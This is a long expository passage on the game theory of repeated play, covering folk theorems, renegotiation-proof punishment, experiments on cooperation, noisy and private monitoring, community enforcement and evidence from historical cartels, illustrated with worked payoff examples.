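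Game theorists had long known that a harsher threat would support these other splits as well. They called this the folk theorem because nobody could say who had proved it first. In the classical version, if a player departs from the plan, the others hold that player to their security level forever. This threat is enough for a Nash equilibrium but may not be credible, since a firm that floods the market to punish a rival earns nothing either.

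Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the threats can be credible. They proved that in any two-player game, every feasible pair of payoffs above the security levels is the average payoff of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. The same holds with more players if their payoffs can vary independently enough.

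### Giving punishers a reason to punish

One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples shows both the difficulty and their solution:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Either player can hold the other to 0 by playing B. But if Column punishes Row this way and Row responds with A, Column gets −2 each round, which hurts Column more than Row. Column will punish Row only under threat of something worse, and Row will carry out that second threat only under threat of something worse still. Earlier proofs by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein assumed no discounting, so each punishment could last longer than the one before. With discounting, distant rounds count for so little that extending a punishment soon stops making it much harsher.

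Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by making the offender take part in the punishment. After any departure from the plan, both players play B for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again. Both now get −1 in each punishment round, so both want it to end. A player who switches to A gains 1 immediately but delays the return to better payoffs.

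With more than two players, there may be no set of actions that holds everyone to their security level at once, and no way to hurt one player without hurting the rest. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Each player's security level is 0, because the other two can choose different actions. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4. Whatever mixed strategies the players use, at least two of them play the same action with probability at least 1/2, so the third can choose it too and get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in that round. If *a* is the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium, the third player then gets at least *a* on average from later rounds, so *a* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, and therefore *a* ≥ 1/4.

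When payoffs can vary more independently, players can reward those who punish an offender. They hold the offender to the security level long enough to cancel the gain from the offense, then move permanently to a plan that gives each punisher a little more than they would have received as an offender. A punisher who shirks becomes the next offender and loses the bonus. Fudenberg and Maskin also use such rewards when the harshest punishment requires randomizing. The other players can see only what a punisher did, not whether the punisher randomized, so later payoffs must make the punisher indifferent among the actions being randomized.

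### Repetition also adds bad equilibria

In the game with actions A and B, A is strictly dominant and (1, 1) is the best outcome for both players, so a single round causes no problem. But repeating the game can leave both players much worse off.

Suppose a public random draw selects A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and both players must play the selected action, for an average payoff of 0.2. If anyone disobeys, both must play B in the next round before returning to the random draws. Let δ be 0.9. When the draw selects B, a player who obeys gets 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08. Switching to A gives 0 now and leads to a round of punishment, for an average of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072. The player therefore obeys, and for the same reason both players carry out the punishment. As δ approaches 1, similar arrangements can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.

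In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium for any δ. Patient players can also sustain unequal payoffs, such as 2.4 for Row and 1.2 for Column. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible between patient players, but it is not a reason to expect it. Rasmusen concludes that claiming a particular behavior arises in some subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game is meaningless, because nearly any behavior does.

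### Forgiveness and making amends

The signers of an all-or-nothing contract may prefer a new contract to carrying out their threat, and players who use the grim strategy have the same problem. After Row defects, both are supposed to get 1 forever, although both could get 2 by agreeing to forget the defection. If Row expects Column to agree, the threat does not deter Row. Farrell and Maskin add that players who believe cooperation is sustainable would hardly give it up because one of them defected once.

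A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never have to follow one of its continuations when both would prefer another. The grim strategy fails this test on the standard table, but the players can pass it by punishing only the one who defected. After Row defects, Row cooperates for one round while Column defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If Row defects during the punishment round, Row must still cooperate for a round while Column defects.

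At the start of the punishment, Row's average payoff is 2δ, and Column's is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. When δ is 0.8, Row gets 1.6 and Column gets 2.2. Column gains from the punishment, so it has no reason to skip it. If Row refused for one round, it would get 1 instead of 0 in that round, but its average would fall to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.48. The original defection also lowers Row's average, from 2 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.88. Row does at least as well by cooperating in both cases whenever δ is at least 1/2, so with these payoffs the more forgiving punishment requires no more patience than the grim strategy.

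Tit-for-tat starts its punishment in the same way, with the offender cooperating while the other player defects, but it then punishes the punisher. Under Farrell and Maskin's strategy, both players return to cooperating after one round of amends. When the temptation to defect is greater, the offender has to make amends for longer. In the variant where a lone defector gets 6, sustaining cooperation takes three rounds of amends when δ is 0.9.

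Renegotiation is more damaging in other games. In the example where two firms choose output, they can share the monopoly profit only if each gets more than 1/9 of it. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third. Farrell and Maskin also describe a version of rock-paper-scissors where a player gets 1 for winning and nothing for losing or tying. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning, but the only renegotiation-proof payoff is the 1/3 each gets in the one-shot equilibrium.

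Some bad equilibria also pass the test, such as permanent mutual defection, which has no better continuation for the players to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the test and the players also can't both gain by switching to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have none. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) proves that such equilibria exist if patient players can pay each other large enough fines in each round, and that the resulting payoffs are nearly efficient. The fines don't require a court, because refusing to pay leads to further punishment. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that a real offender might refuse anyway if the terms seemed unfair. Their results and Farrell and Maskin's are for two players, and in a larger group some members could also renegotiate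 without the others.

### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose the players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly twenty times. In round 20, both defect because there is no later round in which to punish defection. Since both will defect in round 20 whatever happens in round 19, both defect in round 19 too. The same argument applies to round 18 and every earlier round. Mutual defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome, and Rasmusen shows that it is also the only Nash equilibrium outcome.

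At δ = 0.99, players can cooperate forever if the game has no final round, but they can't cooperate even once if they know which round is the last, however distant it is. The failure to cooperate in the finite game depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium and on the players being completely certain about each other and about when the game will end.

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that results like the folk theorem can hold in finitely repeated games if the stage game has several equilibria. Suppose each player in the standard prisoner's dilemma has a third action, fight. If both fight, each gets −1. If only one fights, each gets −2. Mutual defection and mutual fighting are then both equilibria. In a game of two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate first and then defect, but to fight in the second round if anyone defected in the first. Cooperating in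 the first round gives a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and defecting gives 3 − 1 = 2. In a longer game, the same threat sustains cooperation until the final round. However, the players could renegotiate after an early defection, because both would be better off with mutual defection than with mutual fighting.

Slight doubt about the other player can also prevent unraveling. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that incomplete information about a player's options, motives or behavior can explain cooperation in a game with a known end. Even a player who cares only about their own payoffs may cooperate to keep a reputation for cooperating.

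A simple proof by Fudenberg and Maskin makes it possible to calculate how long this lasts. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being committed to the grim strategy, and both players defect for the rest of the game once anyone has defected. With n rounds left and no discounting, an uncommitted player who defects now gets at most 3 + (n − 1) = n + 2. If they follow the grim strategy instead, they get 2n when the other player is committed and, at worst, 0 + (n − 1) when the other is not. Cooperating is better if

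0.01 × 2n + 0.99 × (n − 1) > n + 2,

which holds whenever more than 299 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, both players therefore cooperate for at least 97% of the time. The length of the final stretch where cooperation may break down depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the game.

The result also depends on what the committed players do. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the committed players' behavior can support nearly any payoffs above the security levels in a long two-player game, so reputation doesn't solve the problem of bad equilibria. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

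### Experiments with an uncertain end

The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds in 1950, and both cooperated in 60 of them. According to Barkley Rosser, whose account Econlib (2013) reprinted, Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

Nash objected that the players were playing one large game with many moves, so the experiment did not test his equilibrium a hundred times. He also thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end. On this view, the players should behave much as they would with no fixed end, apart from some aggression in the last rounds. They did roughly this, but one pair of players is weak evidence for a general claim.

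To test the theory of infinite games, experimenters end each game at random with a known probability. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan first did this in 1978. Their subjects played only one game at each continuation probability, against a programmed opponent, and the effect of δ was modest. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected 15 later papers in which subjects played many such games and could learn from them. The data cover 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. From these data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often subjects would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

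| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's subjects | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Later subjects, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Later subjects, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

At first, the later subjects also responded only weakly to δ. With experience, they cooperated less when δ was low and more when it was high.

Cooperation is more common when it can be an equilibrium, but this possibility is not enough to make most people cooperate. By the seventh game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold (T − R)/(T − P), and 49% when it was above. The payoff for cooperating alone, S, also mattered, although it is not part of the threshold. A likely reason is that subjects were unsure what the other player would do.

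One can measure this risk by supposing that each player chooses between the grim strategy and always defecting. On the standard table with δ = 0.9, two grim players get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a grim player meets a defector, the grim player gets 0.9 and the defector gets 1.2. With these payoffs, the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. For any δ on the standard table, the grim strategy does at least as well as always defecting if the probability that the other player uses it too is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 1 at δ = 1/2, 1/2 at δ = 2/3, and 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

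This required confidence predicts cooperation better than the equilibrium threshold alone does. When it was at most 1/2, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game, compared with 16% otherwise. Results still varied a good deal, as three sets of payoffs at δ = 0.9 show. They are rescaled here so that R is 2 and P is 1, which makes the middle row the standard table:

| T | S | Required confidence | First-round cooperation, seventh game |
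|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.89 | 1% | 87% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 70% |
| 4.57 | −0.86 | 22% | 30% |

In all three cases, cooperation is an equilibrium and even a fairly pessimistic player should try it, but most subjects in the last case defected.

Subjects also learned from events that should have had little bearing on their next game. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. A previous game that happened to last fifteen rounds instead of five raised cooperation by about 6 points.

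Dal Bó and Fréchette found that always defecting, the grim strategy and tit-for-tat accounted for most behavior in 15 of 17 treatments. For payoffs equivalent to the standard table and δ = 3/4, they estimated the shares at 40% tit-for-tat, 30% always defecting and 21% grim. People therefore punish defections, as the theory requires, but many do so with tit-for-tat, whose punishments are not credible in the strict sense.

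In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko removed doubt about the other player by telling subjects that they faced a robot programmed to play the grim strategy. Subjects still made errors and leaned toward cooperation, so uncertainty about others can't fully explain this behavior. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects to predict the other player's actions and found their predictions mostly accurate. Subjects also expected behavior to develop differently in games with a known end and games without one.

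### Experiments with a known end

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games that had the same expected number of rounds. Subjects cooperated more when the end was random, as the theory predicts. A later comparison in public-goods games did not find higher contributions overall with random endings, but contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when subjects knew the length.

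For a long time, experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect earlier in finitely repeated games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and reports a new one. In the new experiment, each subject played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. The payoffs made cooperation either easier or harder. The harder payoffs had a higher temptation to defect and a larger loss from cooperating alone.

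In the easy eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90%. In the difficult four-round games, it fell to about 20%. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game required about the same confidence in the other player, roughly 40%. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation because there is more to gain from it, rather than because subjects find it harder to reason back through more rounds.

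The contradictory results came from two kinds of learning. Early on, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settled on cooperating until a chosen round, as long as the other player did, and defecting from then on. This change reduced early defections and made subjects look more cooperative. But among pairs that cooperated in the first round, the first defection came earlier as subjects gained experience. In the easy eight-round games, the most common round for cooperation to break down became earlier by about one round for every ten games played.

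Players thus learn in the direction that backward induction describes, but they can learn extremely slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four treatments. In the easy eight-round games, it was still declining after 1,000 games but had not disappeared from the early rounds.

Reputation may explain part of this. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and judged it a good predictor of behavior. But in the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative subjects had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unraveled. Changing the payoffs had a larger effect. When the simulated subjects from the easy eight-round games played with the difficult payoffs, cooperation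 fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

Cooperation also depends heavily on how quickly players can respond. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), subjects could change their action at any moment during a 60-second game, and payoffs accumulated continuously. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases, even though everyone knew when the game would end. When the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds, subjects cooperated less than half as much, and in one-shot games they hardly cooperated. Cooperation rose steadily as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it approached the continuous level. A defector whose partner can respond within a second earns the temptation payoff for only a sixtieth of the game.

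## Repeated play when moves are hidden or partners change

The grim strategy works only if each player can tell when the other has defected, and often players can't. A firm may see the market price without seeing how much its rivals produced, and a trader who deals with a stranger may know nothing about their past. Game theorists call what players learn about past actions monitoring. Monitoring is perfect if players see the actions themselves, public if they all see the same noisy signal, and private if each sees a different one.

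### What noise costs

Suppose two players with the standard payoffs never see each other's moves. After each round, both see one public signal, which is either good or bad. It is bad with probability p = 0.1 if both cooperated and with probability q = 0.5 if one of them defected. The payoffs in the table are now averages. A player's actual payoff depends only on their own action and the signal, so they learn nothing more from it about what the other player did.

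Two cooperators will see a bad signal every ten rounds on average. If they ignore it, either can defect without consequence. But if they defect forever after the first bad signal, cooperation soon ends even if neither has defected before then. At δ = 0.99, their average payoff is only 1.09 each, barely more than the 1 from constant defection.

They do better by punishing only some of the bad signals. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, works out the best they can achieve if both always take the same action as each other. After a bad signal, the players switch to permanent defection with probability x, using a public random draw so that they switch together. If v is their average payoff before the switch, a bad signal costs each player an expected

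L = δx(v − P)/(1 − δ),

in units of one round's payoff. Two conditions then determine v:

- Each round of cooperation pays R and carries a probability p of losing L, so v = R − pL.
- Defecting gains T − R and raises the probability of losing L from p to q, so it doesn't pay if (q − p)L is at least T − R.

The smallest penalty that deters defection is therefore L = (T − R)/(q − p) = 1/0.4 = 2.5. Substituting this into the first condition gives

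v = R − (T − R)p/(q − p) = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

More elaborate symmetric strategies cannot improve on this. If v is the best average payoff available, players cannot get more than v after a good signal, so their only incentive is the threat of losing something after a bad one. The signal's accuracy determines how much they must lose on average.

The probability x of punishing a bad signal cannot exceed 1, so δ must be at least about 0.77, compared with 1/2 when the players can see each other's moves. Above that level, more patience doesn't raise v. The players punish 37% of bad signals at δ = 0.9 and only 3.4% at δ = 0.99, but more patient players lose more from each punishment, so v is 1.75 in both cases.

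A more accurate signal does reduce the loss. If the chance of a false alarm falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. A greater temptation to defect increases the loss. In the variant where a lone defector gets 6, the loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the whole gain from cooperating. The players then have nothing to lose by returning to defection, so the threat of doing so doesn't deter cheating, however patient they are.

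Enforceable contracts have the same problem if the court sees only this signal. In *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, Chan and Zhang (2021) calculate the cost of a contract under which the players forfeit money after a bad signal. With the numbers used here, each must forfeit 2.5, for an average cost of 0.25 per round. Honest players regularly pay the forfeit when the evidence is noisy, whereas nobody ever pays it in Fligler's contract.

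### Slower news and faster rounds

The loss depends on how accurate the signals are and when players see them. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and faster reports, which all have the same effect when monitoring is perfect. When signals are noisy, shorter rounds and faster reports can make cooperation harder for patient players.

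Suppose that the signals arrive two at a time, and that the players punish only if both are bad. Two cooperators see this 1% of the time, and a single defection raises the chance to 5%. The penalty must now be 25 to offset the gain of 1, but the players incur it so rarely that their expected loss is only 0.25 for every two rounds, or 0.125 per round, ignoring discounting between the two rounds. With batches of n signals, the loss is 0.25/n per round. But the required penalty grows tenfold with each signal added to the batch, so only extremely patient players can use long batches.

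This scheme would fail if players saw each round's signal immediately. A player who saw a good signal after the first round would know that the batch could no longer lead to punishment, and would defect in the second round. Chan and Zhang prove that when a public signal arrives after every round, no way of combining the rounds reduces the loss.

Shorter rounds give a defector less time to profit, as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, but they also produce less information. Wolitzky shows that players can still cooperate if defection makes accidents more frequent, because an accident is informative however short the round is. If cooperation instead makes breakthroughs more frequent, the only sign of defection is the absence of a breakthrough. In a very short round, a breakthrough is almost certain not to occur even if everyone cooperates, so its absence is useless as grounds for punishment.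 In this case, no symmetric equilibrium does better than constant defection once rounds are short enough.

### Price wars without cheating

In 1964, George Stigler argued that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit competition. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled this problem as a repeated game with a noisy public signal, the market price. Several firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The price depends on their total output and on random changes in demand that they cannot observe, so a low price may mean that a firm has produced too much or only that demand was weak.

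The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger level. A price war follows, in which they produce their one-shot equilibrium outputs for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium, the immediate gain equals the expected loss from the higher chance of a price war.

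No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. The firms therefore know that a low price was caused by weak demand, yet they still start a price war. If they didn't, a firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and the firms would no longer have a reason to restrict output. No single firm can gain by staying out of the war, because its rivals are producing their one-shot equilibrium outputs.

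The firms can also make price wars rarer by restricting output less in normal periods. Porter showed in a companion paper that under the best trigger strategy, identical firms produce more than the monopoly output in these periods. They then gain less from cheating, so shorter or less frequent price wars are enough to deter it.

Green and Porter argue that American rail freight in the 1880s fits the model. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war in each normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms then average 40 weeks of high prices between wars and spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

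In Green and Porter's model, sudden price drops help keep a cartel together. Economists had often read such drops as a sign that a cartel was breaking up, and some had concluded that governments need not intervene. The model applies only to industries where conditions are stable, firms cannot punish one rival separately, and all firms see the same imperfect information.

### Signals that reveal who defected

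Punishing both players wastes payoffs that one of them could have received. Suppose instead that each player has a separate public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if that player cooperated and 0.5 if they defected. A player whose signal is bad pays the other 2.5. Defecting raises a player's expected payment by (0.5 − 0.1) × 2.5 = 1, which cancels the gain from defecting. When both cooperate, each pays and receives 0.25 per round on average, so each keeps the full payoff of 2.

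The threat of permanent defection makes Row pay if δ is at least about 0.71. There is no longer an efficiency loss, even though the noise is the same as before.

Such payments do not work with the single shared signal, because a defection by Row and a defection by Column make a bad signal equally likely. If Row paid Column after every bad signal, Column could make a payment more likely by defecting.

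Players who cannot pay each other money can compensate each other in later rounds, for example by cooperating while the other defects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that this can sustain nearly efficient play under a fairly general condition, which Wolitzky sets out. The signals must reveal each player's deviations statistically and distinguish them from any other player's. Patient players can then reach almost any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium, and the efficiency loss shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Under slightly stronger conditions, they can reach almost any feasible payoffs above the security levels. When two players have two actions each, the condition requires at least three possible signals, so a signal that is only good or bad can never satisfy it.

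*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a natural case where the condition fails. Two partners choose efforts a₁ and a₂, and their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Success adds 1 to each partner's payoff, and effort reduces partner i's payoff by c·aᵢ². Each partner sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the other worked.

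When c = 2.8, each partner gets 0.268 in the one-shot equilibrium. If each chose an effort of 1/c, or about 0.36, they would get 0.357 each, the best symmetric outcome. But the project would still fail 29% of the time, and no one could tell from a failure whether either partner had shirked.

In the repeated game, the partners cannot average more than 1 − c/4 = 0.3 at any δ below 1. They reach this bound by each working at 1/2, which makes the project certain to succeed, and by returning to the one-shot equilibrium forever after a failure. Since no failure occurs, they never carry out the punishment. But they work too hard, because the extra effort costs more than the extra success is worth.

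For values of c between about 2.79 and 3, even the most lopsided efficient outcomes have a higher average than the bound. Yet if the partners do not discount the future at all, they can reach efficient outcomes. Radner and colleagues contrast this partnership with the case of an employer who cannot see a worker's effort but whose own actions are visible. Patience helps there because whatever the worker loses after a bad result can go to the employer, who has no hidden action that the transfer could distort.

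### When nobody knows what the others saw

When both players see the same public signal, they know when to start punishing, but with private monitoring they may disagree about whether anything went wrong. In Stigler's cartel, for example, each firm sees only its own sales and cannot tell whether a rival's sales have dropped.

Suppose that Row and Column each get a private signal about the other's move. The signals are independent, and each has a 10% chance of being bad when the other player cooperates. Both players plan to cooperate in the first round and to defect forever after a bad signal. If Row sees a bad signal after the first round, Row should conclude that it is a false alarm, because Column's strategy was to cooperate. Whichever signal Row sees, Row believes there is a 90% chance that Column saw a good signal and will cooperate next. So if Row wants to cooperate after a good signal,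 Row also wants to cooperate after a bad one, and the threat to punish is not credible.

Michele Piccione, and then Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, developed one solution in 2002. It makes each player always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a player's beliefs about the other's signals no longer matter. Suppose that the private signals are wrong 10% of the time, after either action, and that δ is 0.9. Each player starts by cooperating. A cooperating player switches to defecting with probability 0.185 after a bad signal, and a defecting player returns to cooperating with the same probability after a good signal.

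While Row is cooperating, Column's average payoff is 1.875 whatever Column does. Defecting gains 1 but makes Row more likely to switch to defecting, and the two effects cancel. While Row is defecting, Column's average is 1.125, again whatever Column does. Following the strategy is therefore always a best response, and both players average 1.875 from the start. But neither has a positive reason to follow it, because each would do just as well by ignoring their signals.

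Private information can even reduce the loss from noise, because players can't see how much misbehavior they could get away with. In one of Chan and Zhang's contracts, players report their signals only at the end of many periods. With the earlier probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, suppose the contract lasts 10,000 rounds and fines a player slightly more than 2.5 for every bad signal beyond 900. A player who always cooperates should expect about 1,000 bad signals, so the average fine is about 250, or 0.025 per round, a tenth of the earlier loss. If the signals were public, a lucky player would see that the count was well below 900 and could defect for a while without being fined. When the signals are private and independent, the player never learns this. If they are private but correlated, players can partly guess the count, so Chan and Zhang add further side payments to restore the incentive to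 cooperate.

Takuo Sugaya proved a general folk theorem for private monitoring in 2022. In generic games with any number of players, nearly all feasible payoffs above the security levels are equilibrium payoffs if the players are sufficiently patient and each has enough possible signals. The players do not need to communicate or observe a shared random draw. The theorem settles a long-standing question about whether private information limits what patient players can achieve, but it is of little use for analyzing players who are only moderately patient.

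### Punishment that spreads through a community

Players who never meet the same partner twice can't be punished by that partner for defecting. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that a community can still sustain cooperation even if its members don't know who anyone is. In Kandori's strategy, everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who experiences a defection defects from then on. One defection therefore spreads until everyone defects, including the people the original defector will meet later.

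If four players with the standard payoffs pair up at random each round, one defection leaves two players defecting. In the next round, these two meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise, each meets one of the two cooperators, and everyone defects from then on. The first defector gains 1 in the first round and, on average, a little more while the defection spreads, but gets 1 instead of 2 in every round once everyone defects. Cooperating is better if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 for fixed partners. In a community of 1,000, the defection takes about nine more rounds to reach half the players, and the threshold rises to roughly 0.93.

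The victim must also be willing to defect against later partners. A victim who kept cooperating could slow the spread of defection and profit from other people's cooperation for longer. Kandori therefore assumed that cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff enough to make this unattractive. In 1994, Glenn Ellison removed this assumption by letting a public random draw end the punishment from time to time, so that everyone returns to cooperating. This also prevents one mistake from ending cooperation forever.

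Sugaya's theorem does not cover these communities because players see only the actions in their own match, which are not enough to identify statistically what everyone else did (Pei 2023, *Lecture 17*).

Contagious punishment is fragile in large groups, because a community where someone always defects would never stop punishing. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, point out that a large population will probably contain a few people who don't respond to incentives as the theory assumes. They prove that a small share of players with fixed habits is enough to break both contagious strategies and strategies based on indifference.

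Laboratory evidence is mixed. In 2009, John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that cooperation grew when subjects kept the same partner but not when they met new ones at random, and Heller and Mohlin cite this as evidence against contagious strategies. The same year, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari reported substantial cooperation among anonymous strangers in groups of four, with a 95% chance of another round. In a group that small, a defection can spread back to the defector quickly.

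### What a reputation has to record

Records let players punish only the offender. Suppose that everyone can see a mark against each player who defected without cause. The next partner defects against a marked player, who must cooperate to have the mark removed. With the standard payoffs, the offender faces the same incentives as when making amends to a fixed partner, and the threshold is also δ = 1/2, because the next partner can see the mark.

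Such marks require someone to judge every defection. Heller and Mohlin consider a weaker source of information, in which each player learns what happened in a few randomly chosen rounds from the partner's past. Their players are extremely patient and belong to a very large population that includes a few people with fixed habits. Whether full cooperation can last depends on the payoffs and on exactly what the players see:

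| What a player sees from two or more of the partner's past rounds | When full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | T − R is less than P − S |
| Only whether anyone defected | T − R is less than half of R − S |
| Both players' actions | T − R is less than half of R − S |
| The partner's action, but only if the other player cooperated | In every prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S |

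The first condition is that a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. If the gain is larger against a cooperator, players are most tempted to defect against partners with clean records, whereas a reputation system requires them to be most tempted to defect against partners with bad records. Someone who always defects then does better than someone who sometimes cooperates.

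Jackson and Wilkie's public-good table fails the first three conditions, since T − R is 2, P − S is 1 and half of R − S is 1.5. The standard table is on the borderline of all three, but would satisfy them if its payoff for cooperating alone fell from 0 to −1, because players would have a stronger reason to protect themselves against partners who are likely to defect.

Where cooperation can last, Heller and Mohlin find essentially one way to sustain it. Players cooperate if they see no defections in their partner's past and defect if they see at least two. If they see one, some defect and others cooperate. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium with every kind of record.

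A record of both players' actions is no better than one that shows only whether there was a conflict. Surprisingly, the best record hides what the partner did to defectors. This makes cooperation possible in all these games, because players can defect against someone with a bad record without damaging their own. For an online marketplace, this suggests that a complaint from a trader who also cheated should not count.

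Any of these systems can fail if players can tamper with the evidence. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies communities where players can influence their own records.

### How people respond to mistakes

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested repeated play with noise in 2012. Their subjects chose between cooperating and defecting, but in the main treatments the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Subjects saw the other player's actual move but not the intended one. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. When it gave 4, the differences between payoffs were twice those in the standard table.

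This kind of noise is relatively mild in theory, because each player's move is a separate signal about that player, but it still disrupts familiar strategies. When two players both use tit-for-tat, one accidental defection starts a cycle of alternating retaliation that lasts until another accident interrupts it. With these error rates, the chance that a player actually cooperates falls from 87.5% in the first round to about 55% in the eighth. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row is much less likely to start such a cycle by accident, because the chance that two given moves by a steady cooperator both go wrong is only 1 in 64.

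Subjects seem to have understood this. They cooperated substantially more in the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium than in the treatment with a benefit of 3, where it could not. In the treatments with cooperative equilibria, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection, and many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperation after a punishment. But subjects used a wide range of strategies, so many had not settled on a best response to the others.

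Leniency fits the noise calculation, in which patient players should leave most bad signals unpunished. But the calculation also shows that a partner who knows one defection will go unpunished can sometimes defect without losing anything.

### Cartels

Cartels provide a test of these ideas outside the laboratory. Where price-fixing is illegal, members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they have to rely on monitoring and the value of future cooperation.

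David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the Sugar Institute, which included nearly all the cane sugar refiners in the United States and operated from 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Detailed notes from its weekly meetings survive. The refiners standardized their business practices and banned secret discounts, rather than fixing prices or output directly. This made price cuts easier to see, so each refiner had a less noisy signal of what its rivals were doing.

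Refiners also used the meetings to interpret the rules, to explain actions that others might have mistaken for cheating, and to decide whether anyone had cheated. The formal models leave out these uses. A group that can investigate a bad signal has less need to punish everyone for it. Some refiners did cheat, which no firm does in Green and Porter's equilibrium, and the others retaliated only to a limited extent.

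Other cartels used payments between members. Chan and Zhang cite work by Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz on recent cartels, including those for lysine and citric acid, whose members reported their sales to one another. Firms that sold more than their quota compensated those that sold less, often by buying from them. Such transfers avoid the waste of a price war.

In 2006, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on many cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but some lasted less than one and others more than ten. Cheating and poor monitoring ended some cartels, but the entry of new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement to changing conditions were bigger problems. Many price wars were really disputes about how to divide the gains.

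In a 2011 study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. Members may retaliate most when an agreement is already failing, so this does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels. The sample also consists of cartels that the authorities caught, which may differ from undetected ones.

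## What each device needs, and how they compare

Contracts, side payments, advice, delegation and repetition each change the game in a different way, so they require different things of the players and of outsiders:

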